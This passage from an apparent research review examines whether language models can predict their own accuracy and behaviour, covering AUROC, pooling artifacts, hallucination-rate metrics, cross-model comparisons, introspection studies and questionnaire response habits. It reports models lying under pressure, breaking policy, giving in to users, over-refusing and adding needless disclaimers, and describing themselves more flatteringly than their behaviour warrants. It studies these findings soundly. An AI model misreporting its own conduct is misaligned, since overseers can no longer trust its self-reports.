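H is the initial uncertainty and I is the amount that confidence removes. In four small models, I/H ranged from 15% to 30% on one set of trivia questions. Gemma 2, the most accurate model, had the least informative confidence. Dividing by H corrects only for how common right answers are, and it made almost no difference here because all four models were right about half to two thirds of the time.

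An earlier version of the paper ranked Mistral first on this measure, but the automatic marking in that version rejected many correct answers because they appeared inside longer sentences. With better marking, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56% and it dropped to third. Any study of this kind depends on accurate marking, because a confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks like misplaced confidence.

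### Mixing easy and hard questions

Both AUROC and the ratio can also rise because the questions vary in difficulty. In *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, Rahnev and Fleming (2019) imagine a two-choice test in which half the trials are impossible and half are trivial. People would get 75% right overall, with low confidence on every impossible trial and high confidence on every trivial one. Their AUROC would be 0.83, well above the limit of 0.71 for equally hard questions at that accuracy, even though they couldn't tell which of their guesses on the impossible trials were right.

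Rahnev and Fleming found a milder version of this in real data from 31 people, who had to pick out the striped pattern with the strongest contrast. Analysing all levels of contrast together, instead of just one, raised the average AUROC by 0.034 and the ratio by 0.178, although d′ hardly changed. They recommend analysing each level of difficulty separately and averaging the results.

Researchers often combine questions from different tasks when they evaluate a language model's confidence. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 spelling questions right and 20 of 100 olympiad problems, and states 90% confidence on every spelling question and 20% on every olympiad problem. Across both tasks, its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is 0.85, but within either task its AUROC is 0.5. The ratings would help someone decide which kind of task to give the model, as a table of its average scores would, but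 they wouldn't help anyone find the ten spelling mistakes.

Servajean and Servajean avoid this problem by analysing each task separately. Some of their sentences are plainly positive and others ambiguous, so difficulty still varies within a task and the ratios may be somewhat too high. McIntosh and colleagues went further and chose puzzles of similar difficulty that all required people to track two features.

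### Asking about effort and ability

Other self-ratings may be more useful than confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, science and understanding people. After each answer, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, along with the effort the task took, their ability and understanding, and more emotional qualities such as pleasantness. The researchers reversed the effort ratings, so that low effort counted as a prediction of success.

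Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than ratings of confidence did. The best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 0.07 to 0.10 in AUROC, depending on the difficulty of the tasks and whether the model was proprietary. Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, but probably not by much, because there were about 3,200 questions at each of two difficulty levels.

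A bigger concern is that the main results pool all eight areas. The models reported more effort on tasks that call for slow, deliberate reasoning than on quick ones. If they also failed more often on the slow tasks, effort ratings could predict failure merely by reflecting the type of task.

When Bhattacharyya and colleagues analysed each area separately, effort was still most often the best predictor, though each area combined two to five tasks. Effort and ability also largely remained useful after the researchers controlled for outside ratings of difficulty, as did effort after they controlled for the length of the question and answer. These checks make it unlikely that task type explains everything. Calculating AUROC within each of the 38 tasks would be a more direct test, although it still wouldn't show whether the remaining signal is specific to one model.

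In a further experiment, six models reflected before each hard question and could decline to answer. The table shows accuracy on the questions they answered, for three of the models:

| | Had to answer | Could decline | Reflected on confidence | Reflected on effort | Reflected on confidence, effort and ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Claude | 28.2% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
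| DeepSeek | 38.2% | 44.4% | 45.7% | 46.9% | 53.4% |

Declining at random would not raise accuracy, so these models had some idea of where they would fail. But here too, a model could raise its accuracy by declining the hardest kinds of task, without recognising which individual questions it would get wrong. Reflecting on effort instead of confidence helped Claude but made no real difference to GPT.

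The researchers also scored the decisions with F1, which combines the share of declined questions that the model would have failed with the share of the questions it would have failed that it declined. Claude's F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.59 when it reflected on effort. But a model that fails 72% of the questions would get an F1 of 0.84 by declining all of them, so the improvement could come partly from declining more often. Accuracy on the answered questions is better evidence.

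### A medical test with seven errors

For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 fictional cases in which a patient had either Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. He varied their difficulty by making the evidence strong, moderate or balanced, and clear, conflicting or incomplete. He gave each case to GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, in three prompt formats.

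On the 108 trials with a definite right answer, the model was right 93.5% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.876. Its confidence was 5.15 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones after adjustment for the strength and quality of the evidence and the format of the prompt. The adjustment addresses the pooling problem because this difference should disappear if confidence depended only on the strength of the evidence.

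However, the result rests on only seven errors, from at most five different cases. All seven occurred on moderate Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting or incomplete evidence. The adjustment also did not account for which diagnosis the evidence favoured. With conflicting evidence, the model averaged 73% confidence on moderate Alzheimer-type cases and 76% on the matching depression cases, which it always got right. The model could therefore appear to recognise its mistakes when it was only slightly less sure about one diagnosis.

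There is a little evidence that the model detected some of its errors. In the condition with the most errors, its confidence averaged 76% on four right answers and 70% on five wrong ones.

The measures also conflict because there are so few errors. The AUROC is close to the limit of about 0.90 for equally hard questions at this accuracy, which suggests the model used nearly all its evidence. But Nazzal's exploratory estimate of the ratio is only 0.31.

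This problem gets worse with more capable models. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same cases, so its AUROC is undefined. Measuring discrimination in such models requires questions hard enough that the models get some wrong.

### What the "hallucination rate" measures

Some tests record whether a model answers or declines, without asking it to rate its confidence. The testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates a "hallucination rate" from such decisions on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined.

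This calculation leaves out every question that a model answered correctly. Each model therefore has its own set of questions, as in this invented example with 100 questions:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong | 30 | 12 |
| Declined | 30 | 8 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 60% |

Model Y has the higher rate but gives fewer than half as many wrong answers as Model X. Its rate covers only 20 questions, which are probably harder than most of the 60 covered by Model X's rate and may include more with a tempting wrong answer.

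The rate also doesn't show whether a model declines the right questions. A model that declined everything would score a perfect 0%. Declining a question it could have answered correctly lowers a model's rate, because the question adds to the total but not to the wrong answers. Discrimination depends on how often a model chooses to answer both when it would be right and when it would be wrong, and the hallucination rate covers only the second. To measure both, Artificial Analysis could have each model answer every question in one run and allow it to decline in another, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues did.

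## Many models on the same questions

A model's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones even if that confidence reflects only which questions are hard for models in general, and nothing specific to the model itself.

The model that estimated a 90% chance of success on every spelling question and 20% on every olympiad problem reached an AUROC of 0.85. If those success rates are typical of models, any other model could have given the same estimates.

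Someone deciding which answers to check can use the estimates wherever they come from. But the estimates don't help in deciding which of two models should get a question, because both models would give the same number.

Researchers can give many models the same questions to test whether a model's estimates of its performance reflect its own abilities in particular. If they do, the estimates should predict that model's results better than they predict other models' results. When two models differ in confidence, the more confident one should also tend to do better.

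### Twenty models asked whether they can answer

In early 2026, Moran and Whiting tested 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge (SQuAD), exam questions (MMLU-Pro), contracts (LegalBench), competition mathematics (MATH and Omni-MATH) and scientific programming (SciCode), with between 421 and 1,000 questions each. SQuAD questions normally come with Wikipedia passages, but the researchers removed the passages and asked each model whether it could answer correctly without them. The model replied yes or no, and attempted the question separately.

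They first measured how much the models agreed about what they could do. Suppose Model A says yes to 80 questions out of 100, and Model B says yes to 40, all of them among A's 80. The ordinary correlation between their replies is only .41, but the replies give no evidence that the models rank the questions differently. A may just say yes at a lower level of confidence.

Moran and Whiting therefore used the *tetrachoric correlation*. It assumes that each model has a hidden level of confidence on each question, that these levels follow a bell curve, and that the model answers yes whenever the level passes its own cut-off. It then estimates the correlation between the hidden levels, which is 1 for A and B.

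As a second step, Moran and Whiting used *factor analysis* to look for a small number of underlying scales (factors) that could account for the correlations among all 20 models. If every model ranks the questions' difficulty in the same way, one factor should account for most of the variation. The largest factor accounted for 55% of it on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. On LegalBench, the two largest factors accounted for 36% and 31%. The data from the mathematics and programming benchmarks did not fit the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

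Models can agree on which questions are hard and all be wrong. Moran and Whiting ran the same analysis on the models' right and wrong answers, and checked whether the questions that ranked high for confidence also ranked high for success. They then repeated the check on only the disputed questions, those on which 10% to 90% of models said yes and 10% to 90% succeeded.

| Benchmark | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, disputed questions |
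|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | .591 | .230 |
| Omni-MATH | .431 | .075 |
| MMLU-Pro | .376 | .189 |
| SciCode | .277 | .149 |
| MATH | .209 | .000 |
| LegalBench | .038 | –.028 |

Much of the agreement between confidence and success therefore came from questions that nearly every model could answer or nearly every model could not.

But part of the fall is a statistical effect, because dropping the extreme questions narrows the range of difficulty, which weakens any correlation. If the researchers had selected on only one of the two measures, this narrowing could explain the whole fall on SQuAD only if that measure's spread shrank to about a third of its original size. They selected on both, so less shrinkage would be enough. The low correlations show that the models' shared sense of difficulty is a poor guide to the disputed questions, but they don't show that it works differently there.

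### When two models disagree

A shared scale leaves some variation unexplained, which could be noise or self-knowledge. To find out which, Moran and Whiting compared the models in pairs. For each question, they recorded which model was more confident and which did better. They then used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how well the two records matched.

Here is an invented pair of models with 100 questions. They give the same reply on 80 of them and get the same results on those 80. They disagree on the other 20:

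| | Only A right | Same result | Only B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes, B says no | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| A says no, B says yes | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Tau is 0, because knowing which model was more confident doesn't help predict which one succeeded. Suppose also that both models are right on 36 of the 40 questions where both say yes, on 8 of the 40 where both say no, and on half of the questions in the "same result" column. Then A is right on 82% of the questions to which it says yes and 26% of those to which it says no, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Anyone who tested A alone would conclude that it predicts its own success quite well.

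If only A were right on four questions in the first row, only B were right on four in the second, and the reverse never happened in either row, tau would be 0.62. A's AUROC would rise only to 0.82, so testing one model at a time would barely reveal the difference.

In the real data, the average tau was .037 on SQuAD, .025 on Omni-MATH and .072 on MATH. These figures are small but larger than chance would produce.

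Moran and Whiting also calculated what tau would be if each model predicted its own success as well as it really does, but different models succeeded on unrelated questions. To do this, they shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each reply paired with its result. The real tau was well below this figure on every benchmark except MATH. Most of the information in the models' predictions of their own success was therefore shared between models.

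The remaining relation could come from differences in overall ability. A weak model that always says no will look well calibrated beside a strong model that often says yes, even though its reports don't distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. When the researchers compared only models of similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark but MATH. But this left fewer pairs to analyse, so a weak relation would have been harder to detect.

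The average of all the models' replies also usually predicted a model's success better than its own replies did. For seven combinations of model and benchmark, Moran and Whiting asked the model the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used its share of yes replies to predict its success. The group average predicted better in six cases and almost as well in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.62 using its own replies and 0.75 using the group average. Haiku may still have some self-knowledge, since the group average could predict better just because averaging cancels out the models' separate mistakes.

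The models' replies also left out some of their knowledge. On LegalBench, the yes-or-no replies of Gemini 2.0 Flash had an AUROC of 0.47, no better than guessing. A simple statistical model reached 0.79 by counting features of the question and of Gemini's written explanation, such as its length and words like "maybe". The question's features alone gave 0.66, so the explanation added information missing from the final reply.

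### Why mathematics looked like an exception

On MATH, confidence still predicted which of two equally accurate models would succeed on a question. Moran and Whiting traced this to pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length, where the median tau was .129. They found no significant relation when both models or neither had been trained this way.

The reasoning models often worked on the problem while deciding whether they could solve it. To detect this, the researchers flagged replies with at least three of five signs, including mathematical notation, numbered steps and phrases such as "therefore". They had no independent record of which replies contained a solution, so they checked a sample by hand.

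A student who works through an exam paper before predicting her mark will predict it better than one who only reads the questions. Her prediction is useful, but it doesn't show that she can judge her ability in advance. The same applies to a model that attempts the questions before estimating its score, and the attempt uses much of the time and money that an advance estimate is supposed to save.

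It is less clear why pairs of reasoning models showed no relation. If both attempt the problem, the one that fails to reach an answer should answer no while the other answers yes. Perhaps a model that reaches a wrong answer usually treats it as correct, so both answer yes. Moran and Whiting take the result as a sign that the models were calculating rather than consulting knowledge of themselves, but it could also mean that such pairs disagreed too rarely for a relation to show.

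### Training one model to predict another

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own success instead of relying on their unprompted reports. The training data recorded which exam questions each model had answered correctly. Given a new question without the answer, Llama correctly predicted whether it would succeed 77.6% of the time, and Qwen did so 78.2%.

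Llama answered 78.3% of the exam questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have been right about as often as either model. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the two models have equal knowledge of Llama or none at all.

Another of their results is more informative because it uses AUROC, which a model can't improve by always predicting success. A small Qwen model trained on Llama 3.1 8B's record predicted Llama's success with an AUROC of 0.857. Training the same Qwen model on the records of eight models, including Llama, raised this to 0.890. Llama's own estimates, without training, had an AUROC of 0.807. The other models' records evidently contained information about which questions Llama would get right.

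### Asking about behaviour

Exam questions may be a poor test of self-knowledge, because models find many of the same questions hard. Models may differ more in how they behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine evaluations, including ones for bias, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. They used 12 model entries: six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

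In one evaluation by Blandfort and Pawar, a model answered exam questions and the user then insisted that a different option was correct. For each school or university subject, they measured how often the model abandoned a right answer. They also asked the model to predict this rate, and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects.

Even perfect predictions would not give a correlation of 1, because chance affects the measured rates. Suppose a model's true rates vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points. Measuring each rate on 20 questions adds a random error of about 10 points when the rate is near 30%. Half of the variance in the measured rates is then noise, so predicting every true rate exactly would give a correlation of only √0.5, or .71. This maximum is called the *noise ceiling*, and Blandfort and Pawar dropped any combination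 of model and evaluation for which it was below .71.

They then varied what the model knew and whom the question was about. The table shows average correlations with the model's real behaviour:

| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about "capable AI agents in general" | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | .04 | .16 | .10 |
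| The exact test questions | .24 | .28 | .35 |

Seeing the test questions helped the model, but being asked about itself did not. When the model could see the questions, the difference between .24 and .28 was within the range of chance, and the confidence interval allows an advantage of at most .03 for the question about the model itself.

The .35 is less striking than it looks, because it comes from averaging several models' answers, as with the group opinion in Moran and Whiting's study. In a fairer test, which compares single models, a model's answers with the questions in view correlated on average .27 with its own behaviour and .25 with another model's.

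A model asked about AI agents in general might imagine what it would do itself and report that, since the description of the situation still addressed it as "you". Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the instructions so that "you" did not appear before the final question, and again found no difference (.37 for "you" and .38 for a typical assistant, on a different set of data). The test questions stayed the same, so a model could still have imagined answering them.

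Models also showed no special insight into themselves when given records of their own past behaviour. Six models each read the measured records of all six and predicted the remaining results. The average correlation was .24 when a model read its own record and .25 when it read another's.

### A flattering answer

Asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general changed the level of its predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 points lower when they saw only a description and 9 points lower when they saw the test questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their description-only predictions were 7 points higher for themselves, so they were not just giving lower numbers whenever the question was about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar call this analysis descriptive because they added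 it after seeing the test results.

The two questions may also invite different kinds of answer. In a check on the description-only version, 72% of answers to "would you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about a typical AI assistant. A model that answers that it would never give in to a user may be stating a policy, whereas the question about a typical assistant calls for a frequency.

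Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking models about AI agents in general, rather than about themselves, as the less biased question. When models could see the test questions, their predictions were on average 2 points too low for the general question and 9 points too low for the question about themselves. But the typical error was almost the same size, at 24 and 23 points respectively. The general question had a smaller average bias because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In the evaluation of lying under pressure, models already overestimated their own rate by 15 points, and the general question, by removing self-flattery, raised this to 28.

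Newer and larger models did not clearly do better. On four evaluations that suited all the models, the correlation for description-only self-reports was .02 higher for the three leading models than for the smaller ones. The confidence interval, from –.12 to .17, is too wide to rule out a real improvement.

### Models that predict themselves better than others can

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked models about one response at a time. For example, a model might be given the start of a Wikipedia sentence and have to name the second character of its continuation. In other questions, it had to predict whether its next number would be even, or whether it would choose the option that brought in more money. It had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning, so it could not produce the response first and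 then inspect it.

Without training, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples were the only source of knowledge, the two models should have predicted the first one about equally well. Instead, each model predicted itself better than the other model did. Llama 70B beat GPT-4o at predicting Llama by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o is generally more capable.

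In another experiment, the researchers changed a model's behaviour with more training, without telling it how it would now behave. Its predictions about itself changed to match its new behaviour. A model that had only memorised facts about its old behaviour would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

They suggest that the model runs through its response internally and then reports a property of it. The method failed when the response was long, such as a story, and the trained models did no better on broader tests of self-awareness. In a discussion under *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post about the study, one of the researchers wrote that it is easy to find experiments in which models have no advantage in predicting themselves.

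These findings are compatible with the negative ones, because a model can predict its answer without being able to tell whether it is right. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia can predict that answer perfectly, but running through its response in advance won't reveal that the capital is Canberra. The tasks also differed, since Binder and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models answer differently, whereas models tend to fail on the same exam questions.

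Blandfort and Pawar found a similar division when they trained four models in the same way. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its next response rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its description-only self-reports and its behaviour across situations barely changed, from .18 to .19. They suggest that a model computes its next response while reading the question, so training only has to connect that computation to the report. In their view, no single computation contains the rate at which the model gives in to users, so training has nothing similar to connect. They have not tested this interpretation.

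Training models directly on records of their own rates taught them to predict the kind of rate they had practised, but the improvement did not carry over to most other evaluations. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so a trained model's predictions could partly describe how it behaved before training.

### Later tests of the same idea

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raised two doubts about Binder and colleagues' result. First, the models showed little sign of introspection before training, so it is unclear whether ordinary models have any. Second, a fair comparison has to account for how similar two models are. If a very similar model could predict a model's behavior almost as well as the model itself could, the model's advantage over other models would come from similarity rather than access to its own workings.

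Later studies disagree, and they ask models for different things. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about how their answers would change if the prompt were different. Neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model did after the same training.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how much a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped another model predict what the first would do elsewhere. These explanations helped more than those written by models from other families, including stronger ones, that had seen only the first model's inputs and outputs. Some models could draw on their private reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't reason privately before answering.

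In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of other, similar models. A trained model's explanations often matched its own current behaviour better than that of the model it was learning to explain, but only while the two remained similar. This result contrasts with the models that partly described earlier versions of themselves, and suggests that what a model learns about itself depends on what it is trained to explain.

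These positive results concern what a model will output, or why it produced an output. None of them shows that a model can predict which questions it will get right.

### How much there is to know

A model can't show self-knowledge on a test where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the behaviour in each evaluation was specific to one model, as

1 – (*r* / *c*)²

where *r* is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is .83 and *c* is .85, the model-specific share is about 5%.

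The share was about 4% for accuracy across exam subjects, the evaluation closest to self-efficacy, so there was almost nothing for a model to know about itself that wasn't also true of the other models. At the other extreme, it was about 97% for an evaluation in which the model worked as an airline's customer service agent and users pressed it to break the rules. But that evaluation had only seven test conditions, and models had to forecast a whole conversation from its opening.

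The evaluation of bias is a better test of self-knowledge. Models made single yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and about 76% of the reliable variation was specific to individual models. Even so, their predictions correlated .26 with their behaviour whether they were asked about themselves or about AI agents in general. After controlling for other models' behaviour, self-predictions still had a correlation of .15 with a model's own behaviour, so models may have a little self-knowledge.

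Moran and Whiting's study gives no noise ceiling, the highest tau that self-knowledge could produce, so its average tau of .037 is hard to interpret. If two models had exactly the same chance of solving each question, luck alone would decide which one succeeded, and even perfect knowledge of those chances would give a tau of about 0. To find the ceiling, the researchers would have to try each question many times with each model and see which differences persist.

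Yes-or-no replies also leave out how confident each model is. If one model is 95% confident and another is 60% confident, both may say yes, and the comparison records no difference. Moran and Whiting avoided numerical ratings because different developers' models use such scales differently. They could have avoided this problem by ranking each model's ratings from least to most confident before comparing models.

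### Which models define "difficult"

All of these comparisons also depend on which models are chosen. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defined a problem's difficulty for one model as the share of other models that got it wrong. The study gave eight models 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC.

Signs of uncertainty in one model predicted which problems the others would fail, even among problems the first model had solved. One such sign was giving inconsistent answers across seven rewordings of the same problem. Among the solved problems, this inconsistency correlated with difficulty for the other models at .42 on HARP and .55 on E2H-AMC. A model can therefore show uncertainty about a problem it gets right because the problem is hard for models generally.

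The models' self-reports fit this too. Their ratings of how hard a problem would be for "a strong AI model" correlated at .47 and .39 with how hard the problems were for the other models. Their stated chances of solving a problem themselves, reversed so that high numbers meant doubt, correlated at .39 and .29. Both kinds of self-report carry information about shared difficulty. The second may have lower correlations because it is noisier or because it contains something specific to the model.

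Bao and colleagues then split the eight models into two groups of four and calculated difficulty separately for each group. Over all 35 possible splits, the correlation between the two groups' difficulty rankings ranged from .68 to .87 on E2H-AMC, but from .37 to .53 on HARP. On HARP, much of the difficulty that seems common to all models therefore depends on which four models are in the group.

The choice of comparison models can bias a test of self-knowledge in either direction. If the group is small or unlike the model under study, its results will measure shared difficulty badly, and some of the model's general knowledge of what is hard will look like knowledge of itself. If the group includes several of the model's close relatives, they will share many of its weaknesses, and the comparison will mistake real self-knowledge for general knowledge of what is hard. Blandfort and Pawar avoided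 the most obvious case by never using a model to predict the same model with a different reasoning setting. Moran and Whiting's 20 models include several from the same developers, and repeating their analysis with one model per developer would show how much this matters.

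## Questionnaires that ask a model about its abilities and behaviour

Most of the self-reports so far concern a single question or task. A questionnaire usually asks something more general, such as how capable or cautious a model is, in the hope that the answers will predict its behaviour in many situations. Psychologists disagreed about the value of such broad questions long before anyone put them to language models.

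### Broad questions and specific ones

Bandura wanted researchers to measure self-efficacy for particular tasks. He wrote in his 2006 guide, quoted in Imperial College London's *What is self-efficacy?*, that scales "must be tailored to the particular domain of functioning" being studied. The items should cover different levels of difficulty, as his 18 snake tasks did. They should also be about what people can do rather than what they will do, because "will" expresses an intention.

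Other psychologists measure *general self-efficacy*, a broad and stable sense of being competent. One widely used measure is the Generalized Self-Efficacy Scale, which Matthias Jerusalem and Ralf Schwarzer cut to ten items in 1981. According to Testable's *GSE*, the scale is based on the idea that this sense of competence helps people adapt to stress in any part of life. Supporters of the general approach do not think it contradicts Bandura.

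If Bandura is right, a broad question should be a poor guide to any one task. If general self-efficacy is real, the same question should still help predict how someone does across many tasks. Both can be true. Suppose a broad questionnaire correlates at .20 with performance on each of 20 tasks, and the tasks have nothing else in common. Its correlation with average performance over all 20 is then

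.20 / √(.04 + .96/20) = .67

because the influences specific to each task largely cancel out. A broad questionnaire can therefore look useless in a test on one task and still be informative about the average.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, made an early attempt to compare models' self-efficacy with their behaviour. They gave nine models a six-item questionnaire, with answers from 0 to 100, and compared the results with how the models handled 987 open-ended requests. With only nine models, the comparison could establish a relation only if it was very strong. The same benchmark's personality tests showed that a model's questionnaire answers can differ widely from its behaviour. Mixtral 8x7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a questionnaire, but 5 out of 5 when two other models judged its replies to a described situation.

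*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* compared broad and specific questions in 11 models. The broad questions came from a Big Five questionnaire, which measures five general personality traits such as extraversion. The specific ones followed the theory of planned behaviour, in which someone's intention to do a particular thing predicts whether they do it. For example, a model was asked whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game, and then it played the game. Each model took about 54 versions of each test, with different random settings, instructions and questionnaire wordings. The correlations below are between each model's answers and its behaviour across these versions, averaged over models.

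| Behaviour | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Going along with others | .47 | –.07 |
| Taking risks | .22 | .12 |

The best Big Five trait for each behaviour reached only .06 or .07 in the same conversation. This fits Bandura's view, although the specific questions were mostly about intentions, which he distinguished from self-efficacy. It does not test the case for general scales, because that test would require averaging over many more behaviours.

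The specific questions may also have changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict, apparently by acting as a mild instruction to follow the policy they described. Models gave similar answers about going along with others whether the task followed in the same conversation or was done in a separate one (a correlation of .59), but their behaviour in the two settings was uncorrelated (–.02).

The low correlations in separate conversations also need careful interpretation. The 54 versions differed largely in random seeds or settings rather than in the model itself. A model could describe its usual behaviour perfectly and still fail to predict how that behaviour differs from one seed to the next.

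### Twenty-five models describe themselves

Human questionnaires may give poor results because they cover the wrong behaviour, such as going to parties, and omit behaviour that models may show, such as refusing too many requests or adding too many disclaimers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used statements about model behaviour instead. Each model rated its agreement with 240 of these statements from 1 to 5, in 30 separate runs. The answers formed five groups, which the study treats as traits.

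The study measured the models' behaviour by collecting their replies to 20 ordinary requests and having 151 people rate a sample of 300 replies. The table shows how well the models' self-descriptions agreed with those ratings. The noise ceilings, the highest correlations that random error allows, were calculated from the published reliabilities.

| Trait | Noise ceiling | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|
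| Responsiveness | .68 | .18 |
| Deference | .55 | –.10 |
| Guardedness | .78 | –.14 |
| Boldness | .70 | .10 |
| Verbosity | .56 | .40 |

The average was .09, with a 95% confidence interval from –.07 to .18. Noisy ratings cannot explain the result for guardedness, because people rated that trait the most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

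Verbosity is the exception, and the study analysed it in two ways:

| | Averaged over requests | One request at a time |
|---|---|---|
| What the study correlated | Each model's self-rating with its average human rating | The same self-rating with human ratings on one request, repeated for all 20 |
| Result | .40, with an interval from –.18 to .70 | .22 on average, positive for 13 of 20 requests, p = .008 |
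| What the uncertainty allows for | A different set of models | A different set of requests |

Only the second result is statistically significant, and the study concludes that averaging weakened a real relation. But the correlation is higher with averaging than without it, as one would expect, since averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings. The raters saw about 15 replies per request, so many models had no rating on a given request.

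The p-values differ because the second analysis treats the 20 requests as independent, even though the same models and self-ratings appear in all of them. If the models that rate themselves as wordy happen to be wordy in this sample, that coincidence will recur across requests. The small p-value is therefore evidence that the relation would hold for new requests to these models, but not that it would hold for new models. Both analyses compare models with one another, so neither tests whether a single model can predict when it will be more or less wordy than usual.

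Models' ratings of their own verbosity seem to reflect how often they offer further help more than how much they write. The ratings correlated at .35 with how often a model made such offers, but at only .12 with the number of words it wrote. The higher correlation makes sense because many of the verbosity statements were about disclaimers, preambles and offers.

The study also had three leading models judge the replies. For responsiveness, the tested models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with these judges' ratings and at .18 with people's ratings. Someone who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would have thought it worked fairly well for this trait.

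Repeating the questionnaire gave nearly the same scores each time, with correlations of at least .965, but the scores depended on the format of the questions. When questions about the same tendencies described a scene and offered four possible replies, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the agreement scale (a correlation of –.07).

### Random error and fixed habits

Stable answers can be misleading because two kinds of error affect self-reports in different ways. *Random error* differs from one answer to the next. It weakens correlations, but it shrinks when researchers average many answers. A *fixed response habit*, such as always choosing high numbers, stays the same however often they ask. It can hide a real difference between models or create a false one, as with these three invented models:

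| | Success rate | Habit | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | Adds 30 points | 90% |
| Model B | 80% | Adds 10 points | 90% |
| Model C | 80% | Subtracts 5 points | 75% |

Models A and B look equally capable although B succeeds far more often, and B and C look different although they do equally well. Asking a thousand more questions would make the estimates more precise without correcting these conclusions. A model's habit of adding the same number to every estimate does less harm when we compare estimates within that model, because it leaves the AUROC unchanged, whereas random error lowers it. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models tend to describe themselves in flattering terms, and repeating the questions won't remove that error either.

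Questionnaires can detect a habit by including statements that point in opposite directions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write an answer on a scale from 1 to 5 as

answer = 3 + *k* × (trait – 3) + habit + random error

where *k* is 1 for a statement such as "I worry about things" and –1 for its opposite, such as "I keep my cool". Take two models that are both exactly average worriers, one with a habit of +1 and the other of –1. The first answers 4 to both statements and the second answers 2 to both. A questionnaire made only of "worry" statements would call the first model the more anxious, and one made only of "cool" statements would call it the calmer. With equal numbers of each, the two models get the same score.

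Respondents' average answers to the two kinds of statement should correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in habit. For neuroticism, the correlation was –.82 among 20,993 people and +.68 among 56 models. The share of the differences due to habit is (1 + correlation)/2, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five personality traits, the share was 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

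This share can be high because the habits are strong or because the models barely differ in the trait. Both seem to apply here. The models' trait scores lay close to the middle of the scale, and the ten proprietary models had weaker habits than the open ones, in some cases about as weak as the median person's. The result is a good reason to distrust comparisons between models on these tests, but it does not mean that every model ignores the content of the statements.

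Answering habits also distort the usual check on a questionnaire's quality, whether its items agree with one another. Across 29 tests, the models' answers looked less consistent the more reversed items a test had, with a correlation of –.95. The average correlation between items was .61 on tests with almost no reversed items and close to zero on fully balanced tests. A self-efficacy scale whose items all ask how capable the respondent is is vulnerable to this problem, and so is the usual request for a confidence rating from 0 to 100.

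About half of the statements in the original questionnaire for the 25 models were reversed, but few of the reversed ones remained in the verbosity and boldness scales. The models' self-ratings of verbosity may therefore partly reflect a tendency to agree with statements regardless of content.

### Screening out answers that ignore the question

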